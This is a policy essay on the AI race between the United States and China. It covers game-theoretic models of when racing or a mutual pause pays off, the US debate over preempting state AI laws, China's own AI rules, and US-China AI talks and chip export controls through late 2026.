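Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a race between two countries, each of which either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates. The first to build it receives a payoff of *A* and the other receives *B*. A country at the baseline pace has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating a country that accelerates. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and war.

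The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and in a trust dilemma, which the authors call a coordination game, when the left side is smaller than *c*. The left side is what a country can expect to gain by accelerating while its rival doesn't. If being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20 and *x* is 0.2, that gain is 24. A shared cost of 20 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 30 a trust dilemma.

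In this model no country ever gains by holding back alone, however large the shared loss *c*. Once one country accelerates, both suffer *c* in full, so the other might as well accelerate too. Much of premise 5 is therefore built into the model. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one, which would change the countries' choices.

A second version has many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Until it does, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. In the example with a shared cost of 20, accelerating brings a net gain of 4 if AGI arrives. If there is a 50% chance of AGI in each round, the countries will stick to the baseline pace only if a round at that pace earns at least 4 points more than a round of accelerating against a careful rival. If the chance is 10%, a difference of less than half a point is enough. Restraint therefore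 becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches, unless the governments also raise their estimate of the danger.

Careful development probably doesn't bring greater benefits than racing in the meantime, since AI companies plainly think that being ahead is profitable. Restraint is easier to sustain between countries that can punish cheating by accelerating themselves. If AGI is far enough off, mutual restraint only has to benefit them more than mutual acceleration would. But they would need to notice the cheating before the cheater has AGI, because the threat is useless after that. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another set of models from RAND, Root (2026) adds dangers that accumulate on the way to AGI and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

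### When a catastrophe is worse than defeat

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned in reply that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues try to show when a moratorium would serve a state's own interest. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, so its assumptions deserve scrutiny.

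A leader and a follower each choose to race or pause, and four quantities determine the result:

- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far the leader is ahead, with 0 meaning parity.
- **Winner's advantage (*W*):** how much more a safe win is worth than a safe loss. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, so if *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- **Cost of lost control (*C*):** a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states. Armstrong and colleagues never let a disaster be worse than losing to a hated rival. Here it can be many times worse.
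- **Uncertainty (σ):** how far luck can overcome a gap in capability.

A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a pausing state that wins has none. The 15% is an estimate based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Those answers would also be compatible with an estimate of 5% or 30%.

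If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a paused rival multiplies its odds by e^*B*, where *B* = 0.15/σ. When the uncertainty σ is 0.1, *B* is 1.5 and the odds are multiplied by about 4.5. If the two states are level, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

Let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state does better by pausing too once

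*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*B*))*q* − 1

and if its rival races, it does better by pausing once

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^*B* − 1)*q* − 1.

Depending on where *C* lies for each state, there are four possible outcomes:

- **Preemption:** both race. This includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- **Trust:** each will pause if it expects the other to, and race if it doesn't.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the follower races.
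- **Safe Harmony:** both pause.

At parity, with *W* at 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, *q* is 0.5. The first formula gives 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.59, and the second gives 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.86. A state joins a mutual pause once it considers a catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but it pauses alone only if it considers a catastrophe nearly nine times as bad. Between these two thresholds, the two states are in a trust dilemma.

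When *C* rises above the lower threshold, a state whose rival has paused does better by pausing too. When *C* is 1, racing is worth 0.57 and joining the pause is worth 0.50, so the state races. When *C* is 3, racing is worth only 0.33, so the state joins the pause.

If the loser keeps some of the benefits and *W* falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.81 and 5.91. A believable offer to share the benefits, made before the race ends, would therefore make both states more willing to pause. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2, with *W* back at 1, also lowers the thresholds, to 0.76 and 2.16, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the result.

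The assumed 15% matters a great deal, partly because the same number sets both the danger of racing and the speed it buys. At parity, with *W* at 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, other risk figures give these thresholds:

| Risk from racing | Joins a mutual pause from *C* = | Pauses alone from *C* = |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.93 | 5.16 |
| 15% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 21.27 |

A higher risk makes it easier for states to pause together but harder for one to pause alone. In this model, a state that accepts a 30% risk gains so much speed that an equally advanced rival that pauses has only a 5% chance of winning. In reality, some dangerous shortcuts may save very little time.

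Roussel and colleagues also use "moratorium" to mean something milder than a halt. Both states keep developing ASI, with full precautions, until one of them wins safely. At parity with *W* at 1, each still has a 50% chance of losing everything, so the pause is worth only 0.5. A state that valued the outcome of a real halt at 0.7 or more would join a paused rival even if it thought a catastrophe no worse than defeat. The model may therefore understate how much a real halt would appeal to governments that are fairly content with the world as it is.

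### What a larger lead does to each side

A gap between the two states changes their thresholds in opposite directions. These values again assume a *W* of 1, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a 15% risk:

| Gap | Leader joins a pause | Leader pauses even if the follower races | Follower joins a pause | Follower pauses even if the leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 4.31 | 2.79 | 13.42 |
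| 0.2 | Always | 1.35 | 3.56 | 16.38 |
| 0.3 | Always | Always | 3.93 | 17.79 |

With a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If it pauses while the follower races, it still has a 62% chance. The leader has little to gain from taking risks, so once *C* reaches about 1.35, it pauses whatever the follower does. The follower can raise its chance from 12% to 38% by racing against a paused leader, and it keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.56. A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing.

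When *C* lies between 1.35 and 3.56, the result is Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader's pause reduces the chance of a catastrophe for everyone, including the follower, to about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced.

The clearest result against premise 5 is that a leader that pauses alone is still the likely winner if its lead is greater than the progress it gives up. In the model, a pause gives up 0.15 of progress, which is less than the gap of 0.2. If that gap stood for an American lead of six and a half months, the pause would set the United States back about five months. Premise 5 looks much stronger near parity, because a state that pauses alone at a gap of 0 has only an 18% chance of winning.

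The model therefore offers support to people who want a bigger American lead so that American developers can slow down, but in the model a bigger lead also makes China harder to recruit for a joint pause. This effect has a limit, because even a follower that is hopelessly far behind would join a paused leader once *C* passed about 4.2.

Other models differ on how the follower behaves. Armstrong and colleagues expect a follower that is far behind to give up on overtaking. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of this work as finding that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. China is a capable follower and its relations with the United States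 are poor, so the case in which a larger gap raises the risk seems more relevant.

A leader could also give the follower a reason to hold back. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the follower forgoes one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological leadership is very valuable, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

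### What the models leave out

Nearly all of these models treat a state as one person with one set of preferences. They leave out elections and the competition between companies within each country. A president who faces an election soon may care less about a catastrophe in ten years than about a rival state winning the race in two. But a government could also want to stop ASI because it concludes that ASI threatens its own hold on power.

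In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the states choose once, and the race ends when one of them succeeds. Real governments can pause for three months, see what the other side does and start again. Pausing first is therefore less dangerous than the lone pause in the tables, because a state whose rival keeps racing loses only those months. The model also omits the danger that the losing state might carry on and build a second, uncontrolled ASI.

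The model's largest gap is that it assumes both states have the same *C* and know it. Real governments may hold different beliefs, and one that isn't very worried is enough to start a race. For example, when the two states are at parity and *W* is 1, a Chinese government with a *C* of 5 would gladly join a pause. But if the American government's *C* is 1, it races whatever China does, and China then races too.

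Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This is good evidence that researchers and the public are worried, but much weaker evidence about the people who would order a pause. They also cite the Biden administration's main AI safety order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025.

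Two governments can race even when both are worried enough to pause. If each has a *C* of 5 but thinks the other's is 1, each expects the other to race, so both race. In this model, a government that fears ASI gains by letting its rival know, because a rival is always more willing to pause when it expects the other government to pause too.

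## How race framing affects regulation at home

A government needs some power over its own companies to slow AI, and Americans who oppose giving it that power often cite China. They argue that rules take up developers' time, which shrinks the American lead and endangers the country, so even an ordinary safety rule is a security risk. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing, he said that America should "outrace" China in innovation, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes him, calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and companies use the language of national security to resist oversight. An opinion article in The Washington Times extended the argument to public debate, claiming that for every hour Americans spend debating AI, China spends one "mastering it".

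### When a rule would cost the lead

The argument works only if the rule slows frontier development, the rival faces no similar burden, and the delay is longer than the lead.

Most state AI laws have little to do with frontier development, and a ban on deepfakes, for example, doesn't delay a training run. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* lists the laws' subjects, which include sexual deepfakes, children's safety, chatbots and suicide, and the use of AI in housing or loan decisions.

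A few US states have regulated frontier developers. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 are also mainly about transparency. Anthropic supported all three, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. These laws require paperwork and some staff, but they don't make a company wait for permission to train or release a model.

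Anthropic's own proposal for a federal law would cause longer delays. Outside testers would check every model above a compute threshold for its ability to help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, and for the risk of losing control of it. The government could block a model that failed. Such a law might delay a release by weeks or months, but work inside the laboratory would continue, as it would during any release delay. Only a limit on training, or on using unreleased models to do AI research, would slow frontier AI development.

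The importance of a slowdown depends on the size of the lead. Suppose the United States is six and a half months ahead and a rule slows American progress by 2% while China keeps its pace. The lead shrinks by about a week a year and would last 27 years. If the rule slows progress by 20%, the lead shrinks by 2.4 months a year and is gone in under three years.

Opponents of regulation have two good replies to this arithmetic. First, many small rules can together cause a long delay, even if each is harmless alone. Second, someone who thinks the United States needs a two-year lead won't accept losing even a week of it, however small that is compared with the margin. But anyone who makes the second reply must also object to anything else that shortens the lead by a week, including selling advanced chips to China.

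### What Chinese rules cover

President Trump said in a television interview in November 2026 that China has no guardrails, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He was wrong, because China has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms since 2022 and on synthetic media and generative AI since 2023. The generative AI rules require developers to test models before release. Companies waited three to six months while regulators wrote these rules, nearly as long as America's current lead in AI. Since September 2025, China has also required companies to label AI-generated content.

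China's rules on AI products that imitate a person and form an emotional bond with the user, such as AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. In a draft published in December 2025, regulators told providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, have a human take over if a user threatened suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were going to disable custom human-like agents as the deadline approached. The United States has no federal law of this kind.

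But these rules are about what the public sees. The 2023 measures on generative AI exempt research and any system that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a much larger model and use it internally to automate AI research without the approval those measures require for a public service. China's national framework on AI safety discusses loss of control, but it is voluntary.

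The argument that regulation burdens American companies but not their Chinese rivals fails for chatbots and other consumer products, where China is often stricter. It is much stronger for limits on training or internal use, which neither national government currently imposes. Chinese companies wouldn't share the burden of an American cap on training unless Beijing adopted one too.

AI policy also varies locally in China. *Techno-Federalism* (Wu, 2025) finds that Chinese local governments have played a pivotal role in carrying out AI policy and experimenting with it, although authority is more centralised there than in the United States.

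American race language may also weaken the case for regulation in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people arguing for safety rules in China, Transformer reported. This is one person's account, but it fits the idea that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling.

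### How companies promoted the race

Transformer's investigation traces the use of China as an argument against regulation to at least 2018. That year, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data and warned that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

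In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his veto message mainly made a different objection, that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. Lobbyists' loud warnings about China may have helped defeat the bill, but the veto doesn't prove that they did.

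The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had received a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. (Wang, now at Meta, urged the industry in November 2026 to leave its "default path".) When the White House asked for comments on its forthcoming AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission. The company cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

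The companies also spend money on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund in August 2025 that raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements on the same theme.

Transformer has an interest in this debate. It discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that works on catastrophic risks and, under its former name, funded some of the research institutes that promoted chip controls. But most of the article's evidence consists of advertisements, testimony and official submissions that anyone can look up. The article also accepts that some people who talk about a race sincerely believe in it. Amodei is a plausible example, since he uses the Chinese threat to argue for more regulation of his own company.

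Companies also complain about having to follow 50 different sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, made this complaint at a debate in December 2026. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he described state laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so. He thought small businesses would suffer most. This is a reasonable argument for a national standard, but it doesn't depend on competition with China. Small businesses also don't determine how far ahead America's best models are.

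The chief economist of CCIA, a tech trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption.

### The federal effort to override state laws

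DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day Trump revoked the Biden administration's AI safety order. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He spent much of his speech complaining about European regulation, but he also warned other governments against relying on technology from authoritarian states.

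The Action Plan turned this outlook into policy. The White House told federal agencies to remove rules that hindered AI and to consider a state's AI regulations when deciding where to send discretionary money, although it promised not to interfere with "prudent laws". Both before and after the plan appeared, Congress and the administration tried several ways to stop states from regulating AI:

| Date | Attempt | Result by December 2026 |
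|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI regulation, in Trump's tax and spending bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | A similar ban in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and withheld some broadband money from them | In force, but it can't repeal a state law |
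| March 2026 | A White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not enacted it |
| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's | The commission asked for comments |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill | One of its sponsors plans to let stronger state laws stand |

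The 99 to 1 vote is surprising if the China argument is as powerful in Washington as Transformer suggests. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) notes that 17 Republican governors opposed the ban, along with state attorneys general from both parties. Republicans who wanted to beat China also wanted to protect children and the powers of their states. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* made the conservative case against the override. It argues that China could win if nobody uses American technology, not because China has less oversight of AI, and that people need a reason to trust AI before they will use it.

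States kept passing AI laws. Connecticut's governor signed a broad one in 2026 after CCIA had asked him to veto it. Colorado instead rewrote its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it and before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal pressure can evidently weaken a state law even when Congress has refused to override it.

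The FRONTIER Act is the most serious attempt at a compromise. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The sponsors' June draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected at the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He saw the speed of AI, which others cite as a reason not to regulate, as a reason to let states act quickly. In November Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, proposed making the bill a minimum standard that states could exceed.

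### Trump's change of tone and the midterm elections

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether he agreed. Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Republic World, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*). The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that China was the only one happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI (Black Enterprise, *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A ‘Sick Conspiracy’*, 2026).

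Two weeks later Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. It resembles his June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity, which *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*, in The Straits Times, described as largely toothless. The article also reported a split between officials who wanted stronger safety measures and others who feared that regulation would stifle innovation.

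In November, days after his party lost both houses of Congress, Trump told CBS that he didn't "mind guardrails" and would work with Democrats on them. He still opposed any regulation that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China.

In Ireland he had also said "we can put guardrails", before complaining about the people who kept asking for them, so the change is smaller than it looks. But the November version is easier to argue with. If the objection is only to rules that would leave America far behind, then a transparency law or a few weeks of testing should be acceptable, and an official who opposes one has to explain how it would lose America the lead.

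Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than superintelligence, since voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. In CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), Trump blamed the Republicans' defeat on the Iran war, petrol prices and unpopular candidates.

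The new majority hasn't yet agreed on a plan. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker, had left open the idea of a special AI committee, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own powers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats also lack the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate on most bills and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. At the start of December, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, so the states may well act first.

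### Whether mentioning China changes public opinion

Surveys find support among Americans for both leading in AI and regulating it. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI. Eichen and colleagues found in April 2025 that 58% wanted strict government regulation of AI, including 54% of Republicans. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found the strongest support for regulation in China, Britain and the United States.

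Voters tend to favor regulation when pollsters make them choose between it and staying ahead of China. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that meant giving up the lead to China, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. But the survey doesn't show whether hearing about China changes people's minds about regulation.

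The closest test is a poll by the conservative America's New Majority Project, which asked people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for limits on rapid development fell from 66% to 50%, and support for developing AI as fast as possible rose from 19% to 33%. Limits remained more popular despite this large shift. But the same people answered both times, and there was no comparison group that heard a different argument or no argument. Some people may have changed their answers because they thought the pollster expected it, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

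In a 2018 experiment, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults and randomly gave them one of three short news articles or none. One article urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China, another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race would lead to war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of humanity. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the article about China made little difference. The Musk article reduced agreement that America should invest more in military AI by 27%.

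This result can't show that warnings about China are ineffective, because everyone in the experiment, including people who got no article, first read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. The questions were also about military spending and cooperation with China, not rules for American companies.

In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu varied who owned a technology in a pilot study of 199 Americans. Participants were less willing to have the government encourage an advanced technology if a foreign competitor owned it (an average score of 2.6) than if an American firm did (3.5). The study is small, but it suggests that rivalry may make people want more regulation of the rival's technology.

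A better experiment would ask everyone about the same rule, such as safety tests before release, and mention China to a random half of them. The rest of the wording would need to stay the same, because answers in this debate depend heavily on it. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies found that 57% opposed and 19% supported using the defence bill to stop states from regulating AI. TechNet, an industry group, found that 76% of voters wanted a single national policy. Both results could be right, since a person can want one national law and still object to blocking state laws before it exists.

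### Rules that the race itself supports

Fear of China has also produced regulation. Export controls on chips are among the strictest rules the American AI industry faces, and Congress may tighten them before its new members take office. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting chips and using them against the United States. A national security argument can therefore win support for regulation from people who generally distrust it.

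Security at AI laboratories is the clearest domestic case in which regulation can help a country stay ahead. Amodei wants the law to require advanced AI developers to protect their models from theft, let experts try to break in, and work with the government against foreign spies. These measures take time, but a theft could reduce the lead by more. If a security rule delays a company by two weeks and a stolen model would save China six months, the rule protects the lead if it reduces the chance of a theft by more than about eight percentage points. In that case, even someone who cares only about winning should support it.

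Similar reasoning can justify testing. The Biden order that Trump revoked used a Cold War law on defence production to make companies report large training runs and their safety-test results. Even under Trump's Action Plan, CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, was to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered such risks an obvious place for Congress to start, while letting states keep experimenting with transparency rules.

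However, regulation justified by the race will probably focus more on keeping American AI away from China than on protecting Americans from the harms of that AI. A laboratory that keeps out every spy could still lose control of its own model, and its secrecy can also keep out independent researchers who might have found the problem.

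## How race framing affects agreements between states

A laboratory that keeps out foreign spies also keeps out foreign inspectors, and governments that can't inspect each other's laboratories have little reason to rely on each other's promises. The United States and China have still agreed on a few points about AI since 2023, but none of these limits what either country may build.

### Geneva and Lima

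Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and sent officials to Geneva the following May. The Americans wanted to talk about runaway AI, but four participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed this concern as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

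Chinese officials had some reason to be suspicious of American safety proposals. The United States had been restricting chip sales to China since October 2022, partly to slow Chinese AI, and was now asking China to discuss the danger of AI advancing too far. A Chinese official couldn't easily tell a sincere safety proposal from another attempt to hold China back.

Sullivan also thinks the Chinese considered loss of control a remote risk because they were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that Beijing is so uninterested in AGI or so ignorant of its risks. The newspaper noted that China has often told American negotiators it is behind and got easier terms, as when it joined the World Trade Organization.

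*The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026) recounts that Biden and Xi met in Lima six months after Geneva and agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. The Los Angeles Times describes this more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Under the narrower wording, an AI could still analyse radar data and warn of an attack, as long as a person decided how to respond. The understanding had no means of verification, but neither government had to give up anything it valued, since neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war.

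### The talks resume after Mythos

Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but that it didn't seem particularly interested. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of CSIS still saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they believed they were in a winner-takes-all race. If the winner takes everything, an agreement that slows the leader can only hurt it. Mehta's account is more direct evidence about race framing than the Geneva talks, which chip controls would have soured whatever anyone called the competition.

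By then, alarm about what AI could do was competing with the fear of losing the race. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company held it back from general release. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that, before Trump's visit to Beijing, shared alarm about the model had prompted quiet discussions of an emergency channel. Remler said that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair".

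The Beijing summit of 13–15 May produced no signed document on a proposed framework for governing AI, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026). China's Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful, writing that the meeting had helped bring AI "into a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue".

In July Reuters reported that the American and Chinese governments were planning an official AI dialogue. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington was interested because it feared it was losing its advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference that month. In 2024 Chinese officials had suspected that American concern about safety was a trap, and commentators now took the interest in talks as a sign of weakness. Both interpretations largely discounted the possibility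 that the Americans were worried about AI.

After Xi visited Washington in September, the US and China announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that they would also hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The White House named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Beijing's statement, however, called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

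Chip controls weren't on the agenda. The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?* argued that the two countries can bargain over tariffs and rare earths but not AI capability, because both think it will determine their relative power. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, made a similar point in VOA. He thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

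### The November chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department released a rule against renting American chips to Chinese companies abroad. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to any data centre worldwide that gives a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The limit also covers linked data centres, so a company can't avoid it by spreading the work over several buildings.

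The rule covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company, it needs American permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Parties to existing arrangements have 90 days to get a licence. Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also requires a licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and meets reporting requirements.

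Domestic politics explains much of the timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, an executive at a Singaporean company that the US government had investigated for chip smuggling. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the rule as an attempt to calm the public outcry without antagonising China too much. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the work on it. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also explained the outcome of the AI discussions in Shenzhen.

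The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two sides had agreed (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

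The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met for an hour in Shenzhen. The two governments described the AI part of the meeting differently, the US as a commitment both men had made and China as an aim Xi proposed. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military action autonomously. He also said the chip restrictions would stay, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relayed Xinhua's account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and always keep it under human control.

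BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on AI safety but gave no terms. The site is also a news aggregator, so the report is weak evidence of a third commitment. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) noted that the Chinese statement on the meeting didn't mention chip controls.

China then showed restraint by extending, on 24 November, its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* pointed out that letting the suspension lapse would have been an easy way to retaliate. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said China was being patient and had "many options". Xi also has domestic reasons to want calm, since he faces a Communist Party leadership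 congress in 2027.

Trump says he will meet Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). New technologies are among the summit's main themes, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa* (2026). The chip rule could still come up there, because the Commerce Department is taking comments on it until 19 January and can revise it.

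### Whether a lead helps in a negotiation

Anthropic argues that the United States can best engage China on AI safety when it has a large lead. A follower with no realistic hope of winning would give up less by accepting limits, and a leader with a large margin could safely offer something in return. The Townhall opinion column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* also urged Trump to negotiate from strength. The columnist had told a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took over a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination, and the counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

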